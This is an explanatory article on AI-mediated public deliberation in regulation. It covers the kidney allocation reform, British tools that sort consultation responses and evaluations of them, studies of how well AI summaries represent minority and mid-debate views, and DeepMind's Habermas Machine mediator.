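# AI-Mediated Public Deliberation in Regulatory Bodies: How It Works and Where It Fails

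## Why regulators have to weigh values, and where AI could help

In AI-mediated public deliberation, people state and revise their views on a public question while an AI system collects, rephrases or combines what they say. Researchers have proposed it for regulatory bodies, the agencies and delegated organisations that turn broad laws into detailed rules. These bodies often have to weigh one good against another, such as cleaner air against cheaper electricity, and the public seldom learns why they decided as they did. The proposals range from software that sorts public comments to systems that would recommend a decision to the regulator.

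### Broad laws and detailed rules

Legislation tends to be broad and comes out of public debate and a vote. Regulation supplies the detail that puts a law into practice, and officials usually write it with far less public scrutiny. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) illustrates the difference with the US Clean Air Act. Congress set the goals of reducing pollution and improving public health, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to decide what a particular kind of plant may emit. A tighter limit generally costs somebody money. Epidemiologists can estimate how many deaths a limit would prevent, and engineers can estimate the price of the equipment. Neither can say how much money is worth spending to prevent a death, but the agency has to take some position on that to set a limit.

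The EPA's January 2026 rule on fossil-fuel turbines at power plants shows the problem unusually clearly. For years the agency had put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses its air rules would prevent. In the turbine rule it stopped doing so for ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, airborne specks about 2.5 micrometres across or smaller) but still counted the cost to industry, Hirji reported in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. The rule also weakened the limits on the turbines, according to KIOS in *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

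The agency's reason was that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". A spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026) insisted that leaving out a dollar figure did not mean ignoring health. Richard Revesz, an environmental law scholar at New York University, told reporters that a benefit is easier to ignore when it has no number and the costs do. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, pointed out that the agency could have published a range, as it had done before. A range would have addressed the concern about precision while still letting readers compare health benefits with costs. The limit the agency chose still implies some rate of exchange between health and cost, but readers of the rule now have less information about what that rate is.

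Hofweber and colleagues complain more generally that nobody can recover the reasons for a regulatory decision once an official has made it, and that rules therefore become outdated, favour well-organised groups and look illegitimate. This overstates the problem at the EPA, which explained its change of method on page 215 of the turbine rule. But an agency can publish hundreds of pages of analysis without explaining why it gave health the weight it did.

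### Preferences, values and deliberation

A preference is a person's ordering of the options, such as a strict limit over a loose one. A value is something the person thinks matters, such as children's lungs, affordable power or fairness to people who live next to the plant, and it gives a reason for the ordering. Two neighbours may both prefer the strict limit, one because her son has asthma and the other because he thinks companies should pay for the pollution they cause. If new research then showed the emissions to be less harmful than previously thought, the neighbours might disagree about the limit even though their values hadn't changed, and an agency that had recorded only their preferences would have to ask them again. Regulators have values in this sense too. Hofweber and colleagues use the word for what a collective decision aims at, such as fairness to the people it would leave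 worst off.

The usual reference for deliberation is the political scientist James Fishkin, who in *Deliberative Democracy* describes conditions in which people base their views on good information, good-faith discussion and a balanced account of the competing arguments. People can meet that standard without changing their minds. Ticking a box on a form expresses a preference but may involve no deliberation.

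### What the usual channels deliver

Fishkin also gave the field's standard account of why public input is hard to organise. His trilemma concerns three goals: political equality (everyone's voice counts the same), mass participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation. Institutions tend to secure two of them by sacrificing the third. The conflict is practical rather than logically necessary. Serious discussion takes hours, so either a few people do it on behalf of the rest, or it is open to everyone and those with the most time and the best organisation dominate.

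Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, compare familiar institutions on equality, participation and deliberation. A mass vote provides equality and participation but doesn't require deliberation. Online forums allow open participation and debate, but organised interests can dominate them. Structured exercises such as Fishkin's Deliberative Polls provide equality and deliberation but are hard to extend to larger groups.

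The channels that regulators actually use roughly fit the same scheme. Written comment is open to anyone and leaves room for reasons, so it secures participation and limited deliberation (the writers address the agency and rarely one another). It does badly on equality because the writers select themselves. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules on who receives a donated organ, ran into this problem in early 2023, when it invited comments on its *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update*. Many letters came from living kidney donors and the people they had helped, who feared that donors would lose their priority if they ever needed a kidney themselves. One transplant physician who sided with them estimated that about 0.2% of more than 150,000 donors would ever join the waiting list. Their argument that the network had made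 them a promise is a good one however many people make it, but the number of letters is little evidence of how the wider public would rank it.

Hearings are an improvement because they let people answer each other, but few people can take part, and those who do usually attend as representatives. The official record of a 2009 forum on kidney allocation lists seven organisations among the participants, four of them professional societies.

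Polls resemble mass votes in that each answer counts once. A good sample can represent a population, though only the sample takes part. Polls handle few judgements at a time, and the wording of a question can shift the result. In a 2022 survey, the OPTN asked the public and the transplant community to compare allocation criteria in pairs so that analysts could work out the implied weights. OPTN (2022) reported that many comparisons produced moderate preferences or an even balance. Loren Gragert, who commented on the later proposal, objected that nobody had told respondents how much giving priority to one group of patients would disadvantage the others. If that is right, an even balance could mean that people found two claims equally strong or that they did not know how to weigh them.

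A mini-public, a small group of citizens usually chosen by lot to study and discuss an issue, fixes this defect. It gives up mass participation in exchange for equality among its members and real deliberation. Tessler and colleagues add that even these groups can skew towards people with resources to spare, because taking part requires time.

### Eleven years to rewrite the kidney rule

Tessler and colleagues open their case for AI mediation with an earlier OPTN reform that replaced the national rule for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. It is a good example, partly because the OPTN does a regulator's job with unusual openness. Weimer (2025) explains in *Negotiating Values* that Congress delegated organ allocation to this network of transplant centres, organ procurement organisations and tissue-typing laboratories, which also spared legislators the blame for life-and-death choices.

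Under the old rule, time on the waiting list had become the main criterion. A kidney likely to work for decades could go to a patient with few years to live, while a young patient got one that would soon fail. The OPTN's board ordered a review in 2003 and held public hearings. *Changing the Kidney Allocation System* (Formica, Friedewald and Aeder, 2016), a history by people who worked on the reform, reports that the kidney committee then spent three years modelling some 30 sets of rules. The committee's first proposal, "life years from transplant" (LYFT), favoured the patients who would gain the most years of life. Later versions matched donors and recipients within 15 years of age, or reserved the longest-lasting fifth of kidneys for the fifth of patients likely to live longest, which the committee called longevity matching.

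Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, showed the board what the simulations predicted for each version:

| Proposal | Gain in life years | Transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
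| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

No simulation could settle which row was best. At a forum in St Louis in January 2009, the public strongly opposed LYFT, which was hard to explain to patients and bad for older people and diabetics. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts a memorable objection from a patient with an inherited kidney disease, who said that a rule favouring the young would punish people who had kept their kidneys going longer by living carefully. Age matching was dropped next, after federal civil-rights officials warned that it might amount to unlawful age discrimination and asked why the band was 15 years and not 14 or 16. The final version kept about a quarter of the life years in the first row. People who care only about total years of life will think consultation made the rule worse, while those who think a 60-year-old has as good a claim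 as a 30-year-old will think it made the rule better.

The last round of comments, on the 2012 proposal, had modest effects. The committee narrowed a consent requirement to the kidneys with the shortest expected life and dropped a fixed laboratory threshold for some blood-type matches. It did not change the patient survival score, despite complaints about the score's use of age. Some commenters also opposed counting waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of from registration, but the committee kept that clause because capping or dropping dialysis time would have hurt minority patients.

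That clause produced much of the rise in transplants to African American patients after the rule took effect in December 2014. *KAS Turns Four* (Stewart, Wilk and Klassen, 2019) found that their share of transplants rose from about 32% to nearly 40%, then settled near 34%, close to their share of the waiting list. All three authors worked for the organisation that runs the system, but a separate clinical review, *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, also reports higher transplant rates among Black patients and other minorities. So one of the clearest gains in fairness came from a provision that the committee defended against some objections in its own consultation.

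Other problems outlasted the reform. Transplant rates still differed 17-fold between donation areas in 2018, and surgeons still did not use almost a fifth of the kidneys recovered for transplant. David Robinson, who wrote a history of the process, told the Stanford audience that the argument over equity had distracted from arbitrary geographical boundaries. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes how the OPTN had to order corrections in 2023 for Black candidates because a race-based equation had reduced their credited waiting time.

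All this took about eleven years, from 2003 to the end of 2014, which is a long time for people on dialysis. Formica and colleagues say it took almost a decade, and Weimer and Wilk (2016), in *Allocation of Indivisible Life-Saving Goods With Both Intrinsic and Relational Quality*, say more than a decade. Tessler and colleagues say 20 years, which is an overestimate.

Only some of that time was deliberation that software could have shortened. Modelling took years, and lawyers have to answer a discrimination objection whatever the public thinks. But the committee worked on LYFT for three years before it became clear how strongly the public felt. In 2011 it released the age-matching idea without explanation, and some opponents wrongly concluded that patients above a certain age would lose all access to kidneys. An easy way to test a proposal on many people early, and to hear their reasons, might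 have led the committee to drop both ideas sooner.

### From public input to official decision

Hofweber and colleagues write that nobody has yet built the kind of multi-agent system they propose to help with regulation. The account below therefore combines separate proposals and tools, in the order a regulator would encounter them.

The process starts with collecting thousands of free-text contributions, which a sense-making tool sorts into themes or summaries. Officials still choose the question, whom to invite and what background material to supply, and they must judge whether the themes fairly represent what people wrote.

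In the next step, drafting, an AI mediator takes the opinions of people who disagree and writes drafts of a group statement, a short text that they might all accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known example. The participants rank the drafts, criticise them and decide whether to endorse the result.

Combining views is a separate job, because people rarely endorse the same thing to the same degree. Software can use a personalised reward model to predict how each person would rate statements they have never seen, and it can apply an aggregation rule, which turns many rankings into one result. People have to choose the rule, and their choice can change the result even when everyone's preferences stay the same. For example, if a city must place several polluting plants, a majority vote may put them all in one neighbourhood, while a rule that gives more say to those who would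 suffer most may spread them out.

Some proposals also include a record of what people value and why, detailed enough to consult again when the facts change. An AI system interviews people and organises their answers. The interviewees confirm that the record is accurate and revise it when they change their minds.

An AI delegate goes further and takes positions or votes on behalf of a person or group. In Hofweber and colleagues' design, a separate model represents each stakeholder group, and individuals give that model their preferences through an app or website. People supply the delegate's information about them and need a way to check that it represented them properly.

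Hofweber and colleagues want the system to make a recommendation and the regulator to make the official decision. The regulator could reject the recommendation, but might have to publish its reasons. They oppose simply asking one large language model to decide because, they argue, nobody could tell whether the reasons it gave had actually determined its answer.

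## Summarising thousands of public comments

British government departments run about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Analysts traditionally read a sample, list the points that recur, then go through the rest to count how often each comes up. This can take months. An archived government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, puts the cost at up to £100,000 per consultation.

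Sense-making tools take over most of the reading. The Incubator for AI, a software team inside the British government, built one called Consult, which has sorted responses for the Department for Work and Pensions, the Scottish Government and a national review of the water industry. The Department for Transport (DfT) developed another, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. DfT had put 200,000 responses through CAT by the time it published its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). It had rolled the tool out by April 2026, according to *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026).

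### From free text to a report

Officials load the responses into CAT one consultation question at a time. It also needs background on the policy and definitions of key terms, because a language model may misread specialised vocabulary.

The software then proposes themes, each a short description of a point that several people make. Consult finds them by topic modelling (grouping texts on similar subjects) across all the available responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers a DWP consultation on disability benefits. CAT runs language models over the same responses several times, in batches and in a different random order each time. Each run produces its own list of themes, and a further set of model calls then merges the duplicates. CAT also searches separately for points that only a few people raise but that matter for policy, which its makers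 call golden insights.

Officials check the proposed themes. In Consult, they work from a long list and can add, reword or delete entries. In CAT, they must also read a random sample of the responses, which took one to five hours per 100, and write a comment justifying each theme in the final list. Officials have the most influence at this stage, because the next step uses only the themes they approve.

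Language models then mark which of the approved themes each response contains. A response can contain more than one. In CAT, several models classify each response, and a theme counts only if most of them agree.

The result is a table with a row for each response, which the software uses to calculate how common each theme is. CAT adds a margin of error, estimated by resampling the responses 1,000 times. The margin covers chance variation in who responded, but not mistakes in sorting responses into themes. Because respondents are also self-selected, DfT's guidance tells officials to write that a view was "dominant" rather than that 47% of respondents held it.

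Officials write the final report and pick the quotations. The government's transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, says that the tool makes no decisions and therefore has no appeals process. That is fair for the policy decision itself, but a point left off the list of themes is unlikely to reach whoever decides the policy, and respondents have no obvious way to find out that it was missing.

### How an objection disappears

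Suppose a regulator proposes that buses stop taking cash, and 100 people comment. Fifty-five welcome faster boarding. Thirty-seven object that older passengers without bank cards would be stranded. The remaining eight object that a woman hiding her movements from a violent husband may need cash, because he can see card payments on their joint account.

When the software sorts comments into themes, it may put all 45 objectors under "passengers who rely on cash". The label fits all of them, so officials have little reason to question it. But the obvious response to it, a free travel card for pensioners, would not help the eight.

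An official who reads some of the comments might notice. If she reads ten at random, she has about a 42% chance of seeing none of the eight. If she reads thirty, the chance falls to about 5%, which is roughly the standard CAT sets for its main themes. In a real consultation, if eight people out of 10,000 raise the objection, she has to read more than 3,000 responses to get the chance of missing them all down to about 5%. At CAT's pace, that takes 30 to 160 hours.

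Even if the objection gets its own theme, the models could undercount it when they assign responses to themes. Some of the eight comments may mention the problem in half a sentence at the end of a long complaint about timetables. If the models miss four of the eight, the theme's reported share falls from 8% of the comments to 4%.

Even when a table records every objection accurately, the details can be lost when a person or model reduces it to a paragraph for a busy minister. The summary might read, "Most respondents welcomed faster boarding, though some were concerned about passengers who rely on cash." This is accurate but omits the specific objections, so the minister approves the pensioners' card and believes that she has dealt with them.

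### What the government's tests measured

The best-known figures come from the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) reports that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. These figures exclude the work of reading the evidence and writing the report, but the cost is still far lower than that of manual sorting.

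The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This accuracy claim needs careful interpretation because, when the groups disagreed, matching either one counted as a success.

Most of the evaluations use a stricter measure called the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the software's themes that a human reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the software found:

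F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and the software assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The evaluators calculate F1 for each response and take the average. Consult scored 0.76 in its first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*.

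The DWP test was much larger, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the first round, two people reviewed each response, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. In the second, one person reviewed each response, and Consult's F1 score against that person was 0.816. The Incubator for AI concluded that the software agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other.

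This evidence is weaker than it sounds. All the reviewers started with Consult's answers on the screen, and two people who correct the same draft separately will often differ more from each other than either does from the draft. Policy experts had also given feedback on the themes between the rounds, so the two scores don't come from the same task, which could matter a lot. For responses from a campaign website, the evaluation gives both kinds of score for the first round. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly worse than the 0.48 they scored against each other. In the second round, Consult's score rose to 0.86.

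The "none of the above" box is the part of the test most relevant to the eight bus passengers. Reviewers ticked it for the 4.5% of responses that made a real point no theme covered. The evaluators took this as reassurance that the list was missing no common theme, and they were probably right. But 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, and Consult itself could not choose "none of the above". Reviewers added almost three times as many themes to responses as they removed, so the software's errors were mostly omissions. Such changes moved themes by only half a place in the ranking on average, but the ranking check excluded every theme found in fewer than 5% of responses, a rule that would have left out four of the eight bus comments.

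DfT tested CAT in a way that avoids the problem of the shared draft. For 11 questions, people analysed the responses without seeing CAT's output, and the evaluators then compared the two. On live consultations, officials corrected CAT's output instead. The difference is large:

| What DfT measured | Independent human analysis | Officials' corrections of CAT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Human themes that CAT found (recall) | 75% | 90% |
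| CAT themes that matched a human theme (precision) | 50% | 91% |
| Assignment of themes to responses (F1) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Without help, CAT missed 41 of the 165 themes that human analysts found. Half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human list. Some may have been good points that the analysts overlooked and others may have been made up, but the evaluators could not tell which because a language model did the matching. In the independent test of assignment, CAT also received the human analysts' themes, so its score there doesn't reflect the effect of missing themes. The Department for Transport cites an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, in which models used model-generated themes and reached an F1 score of 0.45 at best.

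DfT says that with human review the chance of finding every main theme "approaches 100%". That depends on reviewers reading enough of the comments and not relying too heavily on CAT's list of themes. Judging by officials' corrections, CAT found 77% of the main themes in its first live pilot, so at least some reviewers were willing to overrule it.

The software might also interpret some people's responses less accurately than others', most likely those written in poor English or slang. DfT found no evidence of systematic differences in CAT's accuracy across the demographic groups it could observe, and the DWP test found almost identical results for people with and without disabilities. DfT's test measured how accurately CAT assigned responses to themes, so it would not have shown whether the list of themes omitted something that mattered mainly to one group. The DWP evaluators checked for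 this indirectly by comparing how often reviewers ticked "none of the above", which they did for 4.41% of responses from disabled people and 4.39% of those from people without a disability.

### Whose opinions survive a summary

The British evaluations mostly assess only the table of themes, not the paragraph that a minister reads. The most detailed evidence on that paragraph comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduced a test dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked five yes-or-no policy questions, on subjects such as tariffs and refugees, and five open questions, such as how AI had changed people's lives. A different group of 300 Americans answered each question, which produced 3,000 written opinions. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from batches of these opinions.

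Six new people judged each summary. Each first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. This gave 4,500 human judgements.

The researchers needed so many to test whether software could do the judging. They gave language models the same material, including each person's written opinion, and asked them to fill in the same form. No model's ratings had a correlation with people's above 0.4 on any measure, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together and 0 would mean no relationship. This is a serious problem for anyone planning to have one model write summaries and another certify them as fair. The problem may be smaller than it looks, though, because only one person filled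 in each form, so the study can't show how well a second person with a similar opinion would have predicted the answers.

The researchers then trained a small model on 3,600 of the judgements and tested it on the other 900. Its average correlation with people's judgements was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. They used it to score summaries that 18 models wrote from batches of 10 to 300 opinions. Overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged only from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. Scores rose as the batches grew to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The largest batch tested, 300 opinions, is far smaller than a consultation with 50,000 responses.

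To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 answers to each of two questions and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most Americans' views. Every model represented those who said yes less well than the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was only about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

People sometimes misjudge how unusual they are, so the researchers also looked for opinions that were unusual in content. They converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, then picked the most isolated tenth within each camp or topic. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the others, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001. The gap appeared for every model.

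The 0.036 gap is about 0.3 of a point on the annotators' five-point scale. That is modest, but it is half the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models, so a regulator shouldn't expect to eliminate it just by buying a better model. The judge is a weakness in this evidence. When the researchers compared its ranking of five models with people's ranking, the two agreed least on representation, the measure that all the minority findings use.

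Some unusual opinions may not deserve a place in the summary. One of the texts that the software flagged came from somebody who used AI to help brew kombucha, and a summary for policymakers can omit it. The people who felt they were in a minority mostly did not have unusual opinions, and the two groups overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt this way held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly. The bus passengers' objection is both rare and important, but neither method tests for importance.

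### Does the order matter?

Language models can make poor use of material in the middle of a long text. If that happened with public comments, a person's influence would depend on where their comment appeared in the file. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among the problems it identifies, but its detailed analysis found that a comment's position had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. For this analysis, the researchers gave two models, GPT-5-mini and a mid-sized Qwen3, the first 500 and then all 1,000 comments on two questions.

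*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found a different result for parliamentary debates. The study used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates and had five models summarise each debate. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Speakers got a low score if the summary omitted them or credited their views to somebody else.

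The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate least well. Those by the two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma3, left many of these speakers out entirely. The Claude models favoured early speakers, and speaking order had the weakest effect on GPT-5's summaries. The summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less well, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, which may have lost something. The Claude models' summaries covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mainly because they included more of what those parties' members said.

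The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of text. A debate summary has to keep track of who said what, so leaving out a speaker counts as a failure even if a colleague made the same argument. With anonymous comments, a point made in the middle has often been made near the beginning too, so a summary that neglects the middle is much more likely to miss rare opinions than common ones. Shuffling the comments and processing them in batches, as CAT does, is still an easy precaution.

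Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways to fix the order effect. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help, but summarising in stages did. In the fullest version, a model summarised each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), then combined all the positions, all the arguments and so on, and then wrote the overall summary. This reduced the order effect in all five models. A shorter version, which went straight from individual speeches to the overall summary, worked less well. By the study's estimates, it helped late speakers a lot in the two small models but helped those in the middle little.

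Staging did not remove the gaps between languages or parties. With Phi-4, the party gap became measurable only after staging reduced the number of speakers the model dropped. The method has a more basic limit for a regulator. Reading each contribution separately would help the eight bus passengers at first, but a later stage must still classify their argument as the same as the pensioners' or different.

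### Keeping rare objections in view

The simplest remedy is to let readers trace any claim in the summary to the comments behind it. Consult's dashboard shows the original responses next to the themes, and CAT records an explanation each time it creates or merges a theme. The officials who used CAT liked this, but it is less clear whether it helps them catch more mistakes, since they can like an explanation and still miss an omission. Traceable quotations protect well against invented opinions but less well against missing ones, because a genuine quotation from a pensioner would support the sentence about passengers who rely on cash.

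Tracing each comment to its assigned theme is more useful than tracing each theme back to its comments, because officials could then read the comments that fit badly. An optional step in CAT flags responses that depart from the usual patterns. In the DWP test, rereading all the "none of the above" answers would take about 17 hours at the reviewers' median speed of 19 seconds per answer, which is feasible for a national benefits reform.

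Another remedy is a minority quota, which reserves space in the summary for points that few people made. CAT's golden insights are the closest equivalent in regular use. In the live pilots, officials approved 749 golden insights and 480 main themes, and CAT had found 90% of the approved insights. But officials started from CAT's own list, and those who read a random sample of responses will seldom come across a point that only a handful of people made, so the 90% mostly measures how far officials agreed with what CAT had found. DfT's independent test could have been more revealing, but it covered only main themes.

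*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that fairness constraints might improve the coverage of minority views, but does not test any. If a summary reserved space for these views, someone would have to choose which rare points deserve it. Selecting statistically unusual comments would let in oddities like the one about kombucha, while selecting comments from people who feel outnumbered would mostly repeat common opinions. Organised campaigns could also try to fill the space. A sensible version would probably have officials read a long list of rare points and publish their reasons for dropping any, though this would bring back some of the work the software was meant to save.

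The last remedy is for the regulator to send the draft summary to a few hundred respondents, ask each whether it includes their main point, and read the replies of those who say no. One of the eight bus passengers would spot the problem at once, whereas an official who had never thought about joint bank accounts might not. But if the regulator picked 300 people at random from 10,000, it would most likely miss all eight, so it would do better to invite everyone to check or to pick more people from the groups with unusual comments.

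DeliberationBank shows that ordinary people can do this kind of check on a large scale, and the poor performance of the AI judges is a good reason not to use software instead. But its annotators had not written any of the opinions in the summaries they judged, and the British evaluations compared the software with officials, researchers and paid annotators. Asking people to check summaries of their own comments has the best chance of finding a lost objection, but it also has the least direct evidence to support it.

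## AI mediators that draft a statement a group can accept

An AI mediator uses people's opinions to draft a group statement, rather than summarizing them for a regulator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on people in the UK. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their reading proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The machine acts as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who hears each side in private and then makes a proposal to all of them, so the participants never talk to each other.

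### How the Habermas Machine works

A round takes about 15 minutes and deals with one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. First, each member of a group of up to five privately writes an opinion, usually a short paragraph with a position and a reason.

A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. A smaller model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16. Software counts these predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winning statement. The system repeats this process several times, which gives the group several winning statements to compare.

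The participants then vote by ranking the statements they are shown. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which go through another simulated election before the group ranks them. Finally, each person chooses between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. They trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairs, so that each training example recorded that a certain person preferred one statement to another. The reward model gives each statement a score r for a particular person, and the training assumes that

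P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have the same score, the probability that a person chooses A over B is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made.

The reward model's only information about a person is what they wrote, and the average opinion was 65 words long. Even so, the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the statements' popularity, according to Tessler and colleagues in their 2026 paper. The reward model also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model with no special training for the task. Both models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current general-purpose model would do.

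### Counting the predicted votes

The count uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Statement A beats statement B if more people rank A above B than B above A, and a statement that beats all the others wins.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others head-to-head. Suppose seven people rank three statements. Three people rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so each statement loses to one of the others.

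The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. A beats B and B beats C, both with five votes, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 5. C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has a strength of 5 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 4. A therefore wins.

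The researchers chose the method mainly because near-duplicates don't split the vote. This matters when one model writes all 16 candidates, since many of them will be similar. For example, three people in a group of five might want to lower the voting age, and the model might write three almost identical statements in favour and one against. If each person voted only for their favourite, the three supporters might each pick a different version, and the statement against would win with two votes. In pairwise comparisons, each of the three versions would beat it by 3 to 2.

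### One wrong prediction

The simulated election is only as reliable as the predictions it counts. Suppose five people give their opinions on the earlier proposal that buses stop taking cash, and the machine has two drafts. Draft A would end cash payments and give pensioners free travel cards, while Draft B would keep cash on every route.

One of the five, Ruth, writes mostly about how long it takes to board a bus. In her last sentence, she adds that her sister paid for everything in cash while planning to leave a violent husband. Ruth would choose draft B, but the reward model gives more weight to her complaint about boarding and predicts she would choose draft A.

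| Person | Real preference | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | A | A |
| Tom | A | A |
| Grace | B | B |
| Owen | B | B |
| Ruth | B | A |
| Result | B wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |

With only two drafts, the Schulze method amounts to a simple majority vote, so one wrong prediction can reverse the result when a group is closely divided. If each prediction independently had an 80% chance of being right, the wrong draft would win about 35% of the time in a group of five split 3 to 2, but only about 6% of the time in a unanimous group of five. This weakness matters because a mediator is most useful to closely divided groups.

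Participants can't choose draft B in the real vote that follows if they never see it. Repeating the simulated election helps when the errors are random, but not when the model misreads Ruth the same way each time. Her best chance is the critique stage, where she can say that draft A ignores people like her sister.

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the rankings the model predicts for them so they can correct them, and asking follow-up questions when its predictions are uncertain. They also warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would make those people's predicted votes wrong more often. *Deliberative Machines*, a University of Waterloo thesis, extends the follow-up questions into a reflective conversation, in which a language model asks each user about their values before building a reward model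 for that person. This would give the model more information than 65 words, but would take more of each participant's time.

### How it compared with human mediators

The researchers collected their data between January and August 2023. The project had 5,734 participants in total, including almost 2,500 who supplied training data, so the individual experiments were much smaller.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each group to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The other members compared the two statements, with no critique stage, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

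That is a modest lead over amateurs, and the study did not test professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. People tended to rate longer statements higher, but they still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

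Speed may be the bigger advantage for a regulator. The machine wrote a statement for five people in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

The critiques also seem to have been useful. In the three main experiments, which involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a revision just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further test in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't.

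### Whether groups became less divided

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five split 3 to 2 scores 20 points, and one split 4 to 1 scores 60.

Agreement rose by about eight points on average in the main experiments, roughly as much as if one person in every fifth group had switched to the majority side. In the first experiment, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. When asked directly, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

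To check whether people had been influenced just by reading other opinions, the researchers had another 372 people rate each other's opinions without any group statements. Agreement in these groups did not change, so the group statements probably contributed to the convergence. AI may not have been essential, though, because in an exploratory analysis, views converged by a similar amount in the rounds that human mediators won.

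Another limitation of this control is that participants read and rated short texts but couldn't reply to each other. The study therefore doesn't show whether the machine reduces division more than an ordinary conversation would.

### How much weight minorities had

About three-quarters of the rounds in the main experiments started with some disagreement. To estimate how much each side influenced the wording, the researchers converted the texts into numerical coordinates, as the DeliberationBank study did. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" statement to a plain "yes" statement and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. They used these measurements to estimate how much of a group statement's position came from the minority's opinions.

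On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its weight in the initial statements was 0.29, in proportion to its size, but rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. The weight probably rose because the first draft appeals mainly to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

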